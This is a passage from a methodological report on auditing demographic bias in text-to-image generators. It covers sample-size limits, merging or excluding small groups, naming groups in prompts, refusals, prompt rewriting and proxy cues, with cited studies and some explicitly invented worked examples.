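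*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) examined a related problem in measures of classifier accuracy. These measures use four counts: correct and incorrect labels for members of a group, and correct and incorrect labels for everyone else. With only a few images, the counts can take few values, so adding one image can make a measure jump. Some measures can also be undefined. If a sample contains no old people, the proportion of old people whom the classifier recognises is zero divided by zero. A group that makes up 1% of the output is absent from 37% of samples of 100 images. Software that records the undefined result as 0%, or omits it without warning, gives the auditor a misleading average.

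Briscoe and colleagues propose comparing a small group's score with the scores of same-sized samples from a reference group. They also propose partial pooling, which adds a few imaginary observations based on the other groups' results. In their tests, partial pooling reduced the average squared error for all 15 measures, but it also pulls a small group's estimate toward those of the other groups. With six real observations and ten imaginary ones, 62.5% of the estimate comes from the other groups' results.

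### Searching for the largest gap

Instead of averaging over groups, an auditor can look for the largest gap. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, define a score that does this. The auditor chooses a set C of functions, each of which assigns a number to an image according to the attributes of the person shown. One function might give +1 to old women and −1 to everyone else. The score is the largest difference between the function's average over the generated images and its average over the reference:

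MPR = max over c in C of |average of c in generated images − average of c in reference|.

The choice of C determines how finely the auditor divides people. Jung and colleagues mainly use decision trees, which sort images by a few yes-or-no attributes. A tree of depth one uses a single attribute, such as "white", and a tree of depth three can distinguish combinations of three. The tree that produces the largest gap also shows which attributes are involved, which a single distance score cannot show. For the prompt "terrorist" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score rose from 0.48 at depth one to 0.79 at depth three, and the selected attributes were "male", "Indian" and "Middle Eastern".

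An audit that measures only one attribute can miss bias that appears when several are measured together. FairDiffusion, a method that steers a generator toward balanced output, reduced the gender bias score for a set of occupations by 77%. When Jung and colleagues scored gender, age and race together, the reduction was only 30%.

But the worst-case score can still hide rare groups. For decision trees, Jung and colleagues prove that it equals twice the largest total variation distance across the sets of attributes. If a group makes up 1% of the reference, its complete absence can therefore add only 0.02, and a larger gap elsewhere will determine the result. A group affects the score more if it makes up a larger share of the reference. With 28 equally common combinations of gender, age and race, erasing one combination and spreading its share over the others gives a score of 0.07.

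Searching more groups also requires more images, because each extra group is another chance for sampling noise to produce the largest gap. Jung and colleagues prove a limit on the error. This limit shrinks with the number of images and grows with the richness of C, measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. They estimate that measuring all the groups defined by 27 attributes, more than 7 billion, would take about as many images as there are people on Earth.

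The supplement to *Multi Group Proportional Representations* (2025) reports a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of a "CEO". The researchers treated the score from 5,000 images as the true value, then estimated it 30 times from smaller samples. The largest error fell with more images and rose with deeper trees, which can separate narrower groups. An auditor with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a reliable score for broad groups and a noisy one for narrow groups.

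Jung and colleagues report average scores over bootstrap resamples, so Lum and colleagues' warning applies to their scores too. This matters most for scores near zero. FairDiffusion scored 0.03 against equal numbers of men and women for a picture of a programmer of the ENIAC, an early computer. Under the decision-tree formula, a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.025 with 1,000 images and 0.036 after resampling, so the reported score is compatible with perfect balance.

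### Merging categories

Merging small categories gives an auditor more images per group. If half the images in each group have a feature, combining three groups of six images narrows the 95% interval for the true rate from 19–81% to 29–71%. Merging also removes labelling errors between the groups. If a classifier confuses Latino and Indian faces with each other but not with anyone else, it can still count the merged group correctly.

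Wei and colleagues pooled Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces as "Others" partly because neither people nor FairFace could reliably tell them apart. They acknowledge that their method can't detect whether one of the three groups is missing.

By their regional definitions, the merged category covers roughly two-fifths of the world's population. A generator could match that share with Indian faces alone and never show a Latino person. The category's share fell by 9.9 percentage points under "surprised" and rose by 4.7 under "angry", but Wei and colleagues decline to explain either change because the three merged groups may have moved in different directions.

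Their other merger combines everyone under 40 as "young", which reduces the number of cells from 40 to 24 and leaves fewer of them empty. Young people then make up 92% of the neutral images and 62.7% of the world's population, so they look heavily over-represented. This hides the near-absence of children under ten, who make up about a sixth of the world's population but only 0.1% of the images. Adults aged 20 to 39 account for 87% of the images labelled "young", so any finding about how the generators depict young people is mainly about those adults.

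Jung and colleagues also split ages at 40, but they call everyone aged 40 or over "old". They used only two age groups because their classifier was more reliable that way. In Wei and colleagues' neutral images, about 94% of the people in the "old" category would be between 40 and 59. An auditor could therefore report that a generator depicts "old" people well even if it produced hardly any images of people aged 60 or over.

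Merging categories can even hide a difference that the auditor had enough images to detect. Suppose a generator places half of all white people, 45 of 90 Indian people and 9 of 10 Latino people in shabby rooms. Even with only ten images, the Latino result differs significantly from 50%. If the auditor merges the Indian and Latino images, 54 of 100 show shabby rooms, which does not differ significantly from 50%. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but the auditor misses the difference for Latino people because Indian people make up most of the merged category.

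### Leaving small groups out

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The auditor divides the percentage of applicants selected from each category by the highest category's percentage to get an "impact ratio". *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York allows the auditor to exclude a category from the impact ratios if it represents less than 2% of the data. The audit summary must still justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

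The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added this option after public comments, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the option as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

A worked example in the rule shows the statistical case for excluding small groups. The tool selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, who make up 0.7% of the applicants. Their impact ratio is 0.79, just below 0.8, a common warning level in American employment law. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. Readers who see the ratio without an interval may draw a conclusion that depends on one person's result.

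However, a percentage threshold doesn't ensure that the remaining groups are large enough to measure. In the rule's other example, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of 168 applicants, so the auditor can't exclude them. In an audit of 100,000 images, the same threshold would let an auditor exclude a group with 1,900 images, even though that is enough to estimate a 50% rate to within about 2.2 percentage points. A minimum number of images would identify measurable groups better than a minimum share. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets no specific standard for statistical significance.

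The rule was not written for image generators, but an auditor who applied its threshold to Balestri's audit could leave out everyone except white and Black people for GPT Image, because Latino and Asian people each make up 0.4% of the output. For Gemini, the auditor could leave out everyone except white and Latino people. If the auditor published the excluded groups' counts and rates, as the New York rule requires, readers would at least know that these groups had appeared. Otherwise, readers couldn't distinguish a group that the generator rarely shows from one that the auditor never considered.

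A category missing from the labelling scheme is harder to notice. Luo and colleagues' classifier has four labels, none of them Latino. If it gives a Latino-looking face one of those labels, that face adds to another group's share, and the totals still come to 100%.

A hiring tool usually isn't the reason few people from a group apply for a job, but an image generator determines how often each group appears in its images. A 2% threshold would therefore reduce scrutiny of the groups the generator shows least. If a developer's change to GPT Image reduced its share of Black faces from 2.4% to 1.9%, an auditor following that threshold would no longer have to compare how it depicts Black and white people.

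## Asking for the group by name

The most common remedy for a group's scarcity is to name the group in the prompt. The eight generators that Wei and colleagues tested produced no old Black women in 8,000 images from neutral prompts, but a prompt such as "an elderly Black woman" will usually return one. The auditor lists the groups, writes an explicit prompt for each and generates the same number of images per group.

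### What naming the group buys

An auditor needs 194 images of Asian people to detect a ten-point difference in smiling. Getting them from GPT Image 1.5 would take about 51,700 images with neutral prompts, but only 194 with prompts that ask for Asian people, if the generator complies. To compare any two of Wei and colleagues' 24 cells, an auditor would need about 388 images for each of the 24, or 9,312 in all, which would cost about $317 at GPT Image 1.5's medium quality.

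The prompt also supplies the group label. When a group makes up 1% of the images, a classifier can get half of that group's labels wrong. But if a generator depicts the group named in the prompt nine times in ten, 90% of the labels taken from the prompt are correct without anyone inspecting the images.

*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tests whether generators reproduce a bias that psychologists have found in people, who tend to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than white girls of the same age. Generators show racial groups unequally when the prompt leaves race open, so the researchers named the race "to ensure sufficient sample size for each group". Their prompts asked for a girl in a dress and combined two races, three ages and three adjectives such as "beautiful". Four generators each produced 360 images, 20 per combination.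 The researchers then paid 192 people to estimate the girls' ages and rate how revealing the clothes were, with six ratings per image.

The table shows how many years older the raters judged the Black girls to be than the white girls. An asterisk marks differences that were significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

| Age in the prompt | Meta | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
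|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2* | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2* | +3.5* | +2.5* | −0.5 |

Playground also gave Black girls more revealing clothes at all three ages, and Meta's generator did so at age 10. Castleman and Korolova conclude that these two generators have the bias and that Stable Diffusion and FLUX show nothing similar. The clothing results support this, since neither Stable Diffusion nor FLUX had a significant difference. On age, though, Stable Diffusion made Black 18-year-olds look 2.5 years older and Black 10-year-olds look younger. FLUX's difference of 2.7 years at age 14 is larger than any of Meta's but not significant, so its images must have varied widely. With 60 images per race at each age, the audit can't rule out a sizeable difference for FLUX in either direction.

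### Default depiction and requested depiction

An explicit prompt gives the auditor plenty of images, but it changes the quantity that the audit measures. The default depiction of a group is

P(Y=y | G=g, neutral prompt),

the chance that a member of the group has feature y when nobody asked for that group. The requested depiction is

P(Y=y | prompt names g),

the chance of the feature when somebody did. Castleman and Korolova measured requested depiction. An auditor who writes that a generator "shows old people as unhappy" may have measured requested depiction too, but many readers will take the sentence to be about the default.

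The two can differ because generators train on captioned images, and people don't caption every picture of an old woman "an old woman". A photograph of a 70-year-old judge probably has a caption about the court. The words "elderly woman" are more likely to accompany a picture about ageing, care or loneliness. A prompt that uses those words will draw mostly on pictures whose captions mention age, and these may be sadder, on average, than the full set of pictures of old women in the training data.

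*When Cars Have Stereotypes* isolates the effect of naming a group by leaving people out of the images. The researchers asked five generators for eight everyday objects, first with prompts such as "car, one product only, no people" and then with a group added, as in "car for women". There are therefore no faces to classify, and any consistent change in the object must come from the added words. A vision-language model recorded features such as colour and body type. For each feature, the researchers used JS divergence to measure how much the images for a named group differed from the images without one.

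The average shift was largest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295), and smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234). The researchers infer that the default designs are closest to those the generators associate with middle-aged and white people. With only 20 images per prompt, chance alone would produce some divergence, about 0.07 for a feature with five equally common values. But 74.7% of the 360 combinations of generator, object and group differed significantly from the default at the 1% level.

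Naming a group also made the images more uniform. In 26.6% of the combinations, all 20 images had the same value for a feature, such as rose gold for women's laptops. Other values could still make up as much as 14% of that generator's output, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Even the middle-aged and white prompts moved the designs well away from the default. The smallest average shift is about three-quarters the size of the largest, so an auditor who compared only "a car for elderly people" with "a car" might attribute to old age a change that naming any group would partly produce. The auditor needs at least one other named group for comparison. However, the results concern the tastes that generators associate with a group. A generator could draw pink cars for women without drawing women themselves any differently.

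Naming one attribute can also change attributes that the prompt leaves open. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* tested eight generators with occupations alone ("a botanist") and with one attribute added ("an Asian botanist"). It scored only the unnamed attributes, and the output was more skewed on these when the prompt named another attribute. For instance, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. An auditor who asks for "an old person" may therefore get a large sample of mostly old white men, and have no more evidence about old Black women than before. Naming every attribute solves this but makes the prompt even less like "a person".

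The exact wording also matters. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), an early audit of Stable Diffusion, compared one prompt for a person with 135 that named a gender, continent or country. Its prompts used "a person from Asia" because "an Asian person" could refer to ethnicity rather than where someone lives.

### Requests that the generator ignores

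A label taken from the prompt is correct only if the generator follows the prompt. Some earlier benchmarks, including Luo and colleagues' BiasIG, measure whether it does. *IMPLICIT-Bench* adds a comparison with the generator's default output for the same scene.

Each of its 1,831 items has three prompts. One leaves an attribute open ("A person sprinting on a track field"), one adds the stereotypical attribute ("A Black person sprinting") and one adds the contrary attribute ("A White person sprinting"). The stereotypes come from two collections of sentences that people wrote to test language models. Qwen-Image produced three images per prompt, and a vision-language model that did not see the prompt judged which attribute each image showed. When the prompt left the attribute open, 52.5% of the images showed the stereotypical attribute and 5.4% showed the contrary one. A second judge answered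 "neither" more often but found a similar ratio, 37.0% to 3.5%.

Requests for the stereotype succeeded in 72.0% of images, and requests for the opposite succeeded in 48.1%. The difference depends on how strong the default is, as the next table shows for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.

| Generator | Open-prompt images showing the stereotype | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Contrary requests that succeeded | Contrary requests that produced the stereotype |
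|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0 of 3 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 3 of 3 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0 of 3 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 or 2 of 3 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3 of 3 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

Qwen-Image drew a man when prompted with "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation". Balestri cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues that also found that asking for the opposite of a stereotype had only a limited effect.

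These rates overstate the problem for ordinary prompts because the researchers started with 4,705 candidate items and kept those for which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype. That lean was partly luck, since 86.6% of a sample of the kept items showed it on the original seeds and 61.2% on new ones. But the link between a strong default and failed requests also appeared on the new seeds, and in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the items. Plain portraits seem easier, as the perceived gender almost always matched the prompt in Wei and colleagues' test of FairFace.

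When a model ignores the group named in a prompt, the measured differences between groups shrink, just as they do when a classifier makes errors. If 53.5% of the images for "a woman mover" show a woman and the rest look like the default man, labelling every image by its prompt will shrink a real 20-point difference to 10.7 points. Discarding the images that don't show the requested group corrects the labels, but the images that pass a classifier's check may be the most stereotyped.

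For some groups, nobody can tell from the image whether the generator followed the prompt. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the judge could recognise both requested attributes in at most 12% of the paired images for each of nationality, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. A picture of "a gay man painting on a canvas" looks much like one of a straight man painting. If it looks different, the generator has probably added a stereotype to make the label visible. An auditor of nationality must therefore either assume the image matches the prompt or rely on the flags and costumes they are supposed to criticise.

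### Refusals

Commercial generators sometimes refuse to produce an image, and they refuse prompts about some groups more often than others. *IMPLICIT-Bench* found that Nano Banana 2 refused 44.0% of its open prompts about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. An open prompt leaves the tested attribute unstated, but many of these prompts still name a group. Nano Banana 2 refused one such prompt, "Brahmin people in a general social perception", on all three attempts. GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3% of the same set of open prompts.

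Refusals can rule out an audit. Castleman and Korolova could not include Google's Imagen because it refused nearly all requests for pictures of minors. Neutral prompts produce very few children, so neither method gives an auditor much evidence about how Imagen depicts them. The refusals may well be good policy, since they also block abusive requests. In the same study, Meta's generator refused only prompts with a sexually suggestive adjective. It seemed to refuse these less often for Black girls than for white or Asian girls, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers could make only about 15 requests per prompt without risking a block.

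Refusals can also skew comparisons between groups. Smith and colleagues use the term "censorship bias" for filters that suppress or alter content for certain identities. If a filter is stricter with one group than another, the surviving images accurately show what users see but are weak evidence about the underlying model.

Repeating a refused request doesn't solve this. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a study of requests to transform photographs, sent each request five times. Gemini refused less often than GPT and responded consistently, while GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. If a generator refuses a group half the time, an auditor who allows five attempts will get an image 97% of the time. Unless the auditor counts every attempt, the results will leave out most of the refusals.

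### The prompt the generator actually receives

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model sees it. Users usually can't switch this off, and web interfaces don't show them the rewritten prompt. An audit of such a system therefore measures the rewriter and the image model together.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) used named groups as a reference set. They combined 17 phrases for ethnicity with four for gender, generated 2,040 images from the resulting 68 prompts, and sorted the images into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then generated images of 146 professions without naming a group and recorded which cluster each image most resembled. Of these images, 40.1% most resembled the cluster with mostly white men. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the actual workforce is Black, but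 only 4.5% of DALL·E 2's images fell in clusters associated with the word "Black".

The method avoids assigning a race to each face, but it depends on Black doctors looking much the same whether or not the prompt mentions race. If mentioning race changes how they are depicted, some Black doctors generated without it will fall into other clusters, and their estimated share will be too low. Luccioni and colleagues also warned that they could not control for hidden changes to DALL·E 2's prompts. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced a technique for making the output more diverse, and many people guessed that it worked by adding words to the prompt.

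Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied the rewritten text itself. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 everyday subjects in English, such as "a living room". They added a place to each subject and translated it into a language spoken there, using 31 pairings of place and language across 15 languages. Including the original English versions, this gives 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts. They submitted these to three systems that disclose the rewritten prompt to paying developers: DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5.

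They first measured how far the rewritten prompt for a place differed in meaning from the rewritten prompt without one. The United States differed least in all three systems, with scores of 0.21 to 0.31, and Finland had the highest score, 0.47. Language explains some of this, because the prompts for the United States were in English, like the baseline. But it can't explain all of it, because Australia and India also had English prompts and both scored higher than Germany.

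The added words were often national clichés, whatever the subject. For Switzerland and the Nordic places, 77–96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of ten characteristic words, such as "snow" or "chalet". DALL·E 3's rewriter turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids behind. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to "an opposition politician in Australia".

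To test whether the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts from GPT Image 1.5 to two image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. The prompts covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped images in both models, with kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones and pubs for the United Kingdom. The rewritten prompts are also longer, and more detail of any kind would make pictures more specific, but length alone doesn't explain why the added details are national stereotypes.

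The experiment shows that the rewriter is one source of stereotypes, but the image models also gave Indian people bindis and dhotis with the original prompts. Across the three commercial systems, 33–46% of the words that distinguished descriptions of one place's images were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts, so the rest came from somewhere else. The researchers also chose a small, cheap rewriter for GPT Image 1.5, and a larger one might behave differently.

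Rewriting can also turn a neutral prompt into one that names groups. When Urman and colleagues submitted "a family", DALL·E 3's rewriter, a language model, specified an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. An auditor who saw only the picture would count all five as unprompted depictions of their groups. If a rewriter did the same to some of Balestri's neutral prompts, the 38 Black faces from GPT Image 1.5 would partly reflect what the model produces when a prompt names the group.

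Auditors should therefore save the rewritten prompt with every image, where the provider allows it. xAI's system stopped returning that text around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues had to leave it out. With open models, auditors can also remove the standing instructions that guide the rewriting. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, removing them greatly reduced the number of demographic words in the decoded text.

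### Comparing named and unprompted images

An auditor can test whether images of a group requested by name are a reasonable substitute for the images of it that appear by default, at least for groups that appear often enough without a request. This check is inferred from the studies above, none of which carried it out. The auditor picks one such group and a common group, then measures how each looks under the neutral prompt and when named. The same classifier should label all the images. The auditor should also set aside any "neutral" image whose rewritten prompt names a group. Otherwise the auditor will be comparing named images with other named images, and they will match whatever the generator does by default.

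Wan2.1 and Qwen-Image each produced about 200 Black faces in 1,000 neutral images, enough for a rough comparison. The smiling rates in this example are invented.

| | Neutral prompt | Group named in the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people who smile | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | +25 points |
| White people who smile | 200 of 400 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | +5 points |
| Gap between the groups | 0 points | 20 points | +20 points |

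An audit that used only explicit prompts would find that the generator shows Black people smiling 20 percentage points more often than white people, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 26 points. In the unprompted images, the estimated gap is zero, plus or minus 8.5 points. The two gaps differ by 20 points, with an interval of about 9 to 31, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For this generator, the racial gap in smiling under explicit prompts is a poor guide to the gap in unprompted images.

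If naming had raised both groups' rates by 25 points, the gap would have stayed at zero. The explicit audit would then have overstated how often people smile but still correctly measured the difference between the groups, which is usually what a bias audit is meant to measure.

Showing agreement takes more images than showing a large disagreement. If half the people in every group smile, showing with 80% power that the gap changes by less than ten points takes about 1,050 images in each of the four samples. Even if the other three samples are so large that their sampling errors are negligible, the group's unprompted sample needs about 263 images. At the 2.4% share that Black people had in GPT Image 1.5, getting that many requires generating about 11,100 images from neutral prompts, which costs $377 at medium quality.

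If groups look the same whether or not the prompt names them, that would justify using explicit prompts for the groups and features the auditor checked, on that generator. It would be much weaker evidence about groups that never appear unprompted. An auditor can check only groups that the generator shows fairly often, and naming these groups probably changes their depiction least. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, the objects changed least for the groups closest to the default. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, requests succeeded most often when they agreed with a strong default. Finding that Black men look the same named and unnamed would therefore be only a modest reason to expect the same of old Black women.

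Disagreement is more informative. If naming distorts the depiction of a group that makes up 20% of the output, there is little reason to trust it for a group that does not appear in the output at all. An auditor could also run the check on several groups and see whether the change grows as their shares shrink. A clear trend would be a reason to doubt naming for the missing groups, although extending the trend to a share of zero would again be extrapolation.

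### Users also name groups

A defender of explicit prompts can reply that no substitution is needed, because some users do ask for a group by name. Someone making a leaflet for a care home asks for "an elderly woman", and a teacher illustrating a lesson on Nigeria asks for Nigerians. For these users, requested depiction is what matters. And if a generator never shows old Black women by default, any who appear in its output are there because a prompt called for them in some way.

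This is a good reason to run such audits, and it makes Castleman and Korolova's results important whatever the default is. However, the audits support conclusions only about requests like the ones the auditor made. The prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench* come from English sentences about stereotypes that mostly concern the United States, and few people are likely to type "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait". Users can also request a group without naming it, by asking for a picture of a grandmother's birthday or a street in Lagos. Mucher and colleagues used surnames, places and occupations for a similar reason.

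The reply also affects which groups an auditor should compare. Castleman and Korolova named the race of both the Black and the white girls, which makes the two sets of prompts alike. But a user who wants a white person from a generator that draws mostly white people has little need to say so. Users therefore see the difference between Black people they asked for and white people they didn't ask for. In the invented example, that gap is 25 points (75% against 50%), compared with 20 points between the two named groups and zero between the two unprompted ones.

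## Indirect cues, edited photographs and steered sampling

Naming a group in the prompt can change how the generator depicts it, so researchers have looked for ways to get images of a rare group without naming it. An auditor can hint at the group with a surname or a place, ask the generator to edit a photograph of a real person, or alter the sampling so that unusual images come up more often.

### Surnames, places and occupations

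Mucher and colleagues used three prompt templates in their audit: "A person with the last name [surname]", "A person from [geographic area]" and "A person who works as a [occupation]". They filled each template with 50 surnames, places or occupations, choosing those most strongly represented in each racial group in American census data. They made 100 images per prompt with each of three generators and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 45,000 by race. They compared the racial shares for each prompt with the census figures for that surname, place or occupation.

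Mucher and colleagues use proxies mostly for legal reasons. The US Supreme Court has called it "patently unconstitutional" to adjust representation to mirror the surrounding community, and a public body might be compelling speech if it made companies meet racial targets for images. But courts and agencies accept evidence from traits that correlate with race without mentioning it. Bias against "ethnic" names can indicate discrimination in employment, refusing mortgages by neighbourhood can show it in housing, and oddly shaped electoral districts can show it in voting. Mucher and colleagues argue that a school district could measure how a generator responds to such cues without setting a target. The audit still labels every image by race. They defend this by arguing that it classifies pictures for an investigation and does not distribute benefits among people.

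The table gives the average total variation distance between the generated shares and the census shares.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

All three generators showed Black people less often than their census share. Imagen 4 Fast did not reach that share for any prompt where it was above 5%, and fell furthest short on surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. Flux Schnell and Imagen showed too many white people, while Stable Diffusion showed too few. Stable Diffusion also showed too many Asian CEOs and actors and too few Asian nail technicians. The generators did best on surnames with a clear national origin, such as "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", where every distance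 was below 0.1.

Stable Diffusion has the largest average distance from the census but the most varied skin tones, so average distance doesn't capture everything an auditor might care about. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the faces labelled Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images, 48.0 in Flux Schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen's.

The proxies worked worst for collecting images of a rare group on Imagen, where the auditor needed them most. The 172 people labelled Black made up only 1.1% of the images from that model.

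Proxies also work better for some groups than for others. Surnames and cities are weak cues for age, and an occupation that strongly suggests old age, such as "retired teacher", almost states it outright. When the group is defined by nationality, "a person from Lagos" is already an explicit prompt.

### When a group appears under only a few prompts

If most of a group's images come from a few prompts, a difference between groups may be a difference between prompts. Statisticians call this confounding. In the invented example below, two prompts produce 100 images each, and the auditor counts how many people wear formal clothes.

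| | Black people in formal clothes | White people in formal clothes |
|---|---|---|
| "A person from Memphis" | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| "A person who works as a lawyer" | 7 of 10 (70%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Both prompts together | 19 of 50 (38%) | 81 of 150 (54%) |

Under each prompt, the generator shows both groups in formal clothes at the same rate. But most of the Black people appear in images from the Memphis prompt, where few people of any race wear formal clothes, so the combined figures show a 16-point gap. Generating more images from the same two prompts would only make this false gap look more certain.

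In Mucher and colleagues' results, the Black people in Flux Schnell's images had lighter skin under the occupation prompts than under the surname and place prompts. The average skin tone of a generator's Black faces therefore depends partly on the prompts used. If Imagen's 172 Black faces came from a different mix of prompts than Stable Diffusion's, some of the 18.6-point difference in lightness would be due to that difference in prompts.

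The remedy is to compare groups within each prompt and then average the differences, giving more weight to prompts with more images of both groups. In the example, the difference is zero for both Memphis and lawyers, so the average is zero.

A prompt can contribute only if it produces both groups. Almost everyone with the surname Chen is Asian, so a generator that matches the census for "Chen" leaves the auditor with no one to compare the Asian faces with. A prompt that produces two Black people and 98 white people allows a comparison, but it is only about as informative as comparing two images of Black people with a known white rate. Imagen averaged just over one Black person per prompt, 172 in total. Even if all 172 had appeared alongside plenty of white people, there would be fewer than the 194 images needed to detect a ten-point difference.

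When no prompt produces both groups, the auditor can only compare sets of prompts, such as one set using a dozen surnames common among Black Americans and another using a dozen common among white Americans. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of surnames than to the number of images, because another hundred images of "a person with the last name Charles" would improve the estimate for that surname only.

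### Forty faces and 780 pairs

Mucher and colleagues also measured how much the faces in a group resemble one another, because near-identical faces can be a sign of stereotyping. Face-recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two faces was the cosine of the angle between their lists, where 1 means the lists point the same way. In all three generators, faces with darker skin were more alike. The effect was largest in Imagen, where average similarity was 0.405 for faces with a skin lightness below 40 and 0.183 for those between 40 and 55.

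The 40 faces in Imagen's darkest band make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. Each face belongs to 39 of them, so one unusual face lowers 39 similarities at once.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the similarity of two faces is the overall average, plus an amount for how typical each face is, plus something particular to the pair. Suppose also that similarities have a standard deviation of 0.10 and that half of their variance comes from the individual faces. The variance due to each face is then 0.0025, and the standard error of the average is

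√(4 × 0.0025/40 + 0.005/780) ≈ 0.016.

An auditor who treated the pairs as independent would calculate 0.10/√780, or about 0.0036. Under these assumptions, the 780 pairs provide about as much information as 39 independent pairs.

The gap of 0.222 between the two bands would easily survive this correction. Confounding with the prompt is a bigger threat, because faces from the same prompt tend to look alike. The faces Imagen generated for the surname "Nguyen" were more similar to one another than to other faces, by 0.239. Some of that difference comes from shared race, but it gives a rough idea of how strong a prompt's effect can be. If the 40 dark faces came from two prompts, 20 from each, then 380 of the 780 pairs (49%) would share a prompt. Those pairs could raise the average similarity by about 0.12, roughly half the gap. A large group spread over 150 prompts would have hardly any such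 pairs.

The pattern appeared under all three kinds of prompt, so one or two odd prompts are unlikely to explain all of it. The face-recognition model may also contribute, since a model trained on few dark faces may be worse at telling them apart. Running the model on real photographs of different people would show whether it gives dark faces higher similarities there too. To remove the effect of the prompts, an auditor can average only pairs of images from different prompts, then recalculate the result leaving out one prompt at a time to see how much it changes.

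### Editing photographs of chosen people

Many image models can edit a photograph according to a written instruction, which lets an auditor choose who appears. In *New Job, New Gender?*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test called BiasPainter. They cite an earlier study in which more than 90% of the generated people were white, which made it impossible to study bias in how other groups are treated.

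They collected 54 photographs, three for each combination of three races (white, Black and East Asian), two sexes and three age groups. They also wrote 228 prompts about professions, objects, personalities and activities, such as "a person who is a lawyer" and "a person with a book". Ten annotators had rated the words, and the researchers dropped those that seemed tied to a race, sex or age. Each of six models then edited every photograph with every prompt, giving 12,312 edits per model.

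A neutral prompt should leave the person's sex, age and race alone, so BiasPainter scores the change in each.

- **Sex:** +1 if a man becomes a woman, −1 if a woman becomes a man, and 0 otherwise.
- **Age:** the change in estimated age divided by 25 years.
- **Race:** the change in the brightness of the skin divided by 20 grey levels.

A word's score is the average over photographs, and the model's score is the average absolute value of its word scores.

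"Nurse", "secretary" and "receptionist" tended to turn men into women, and "CEO", "lawyer" and "president" did the reverse. "Taxi driver" was among the three professions that darkened skin most in four of the six models. The three Stable Diffusion models had the highest overall scores, at 0.65 to 0.66, and InstructPix2Pix had the lowest, at 0.42.

The word scores are probably based on fewer photographs than the design suggests. Several words have a sex score of 1.0, which is impossible for an average over all 54 photographs because half of them already show women. The sex scores for the most biased personality and profession words are also all multiples of one ninth. The researchers may have averaged over nine photographs of men or nine of women, one for each combination of race and age. In that case, a score of nine out of nine would have a 95% interval from 70% to 100%. The published words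 are also the most extreme of 228.

Human annotators agreed with BiasPainter's verdicts 90.8% of the time. For age and skin tone, however, the researchers checked only clear cases, those with scores above 1, below -1 or within 0.2 of zero. Including borderline edits would probably have lowered the agreement rate. When the researchers added an instruction to keep the person's sex, race and age the same, the average score for the most biased professions fell from 0.98 to 0.40 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.79 in version 2.1. Some of these declines could have happened without the instruction, because professions picked for their extreme scores tend to score lower on a second run.

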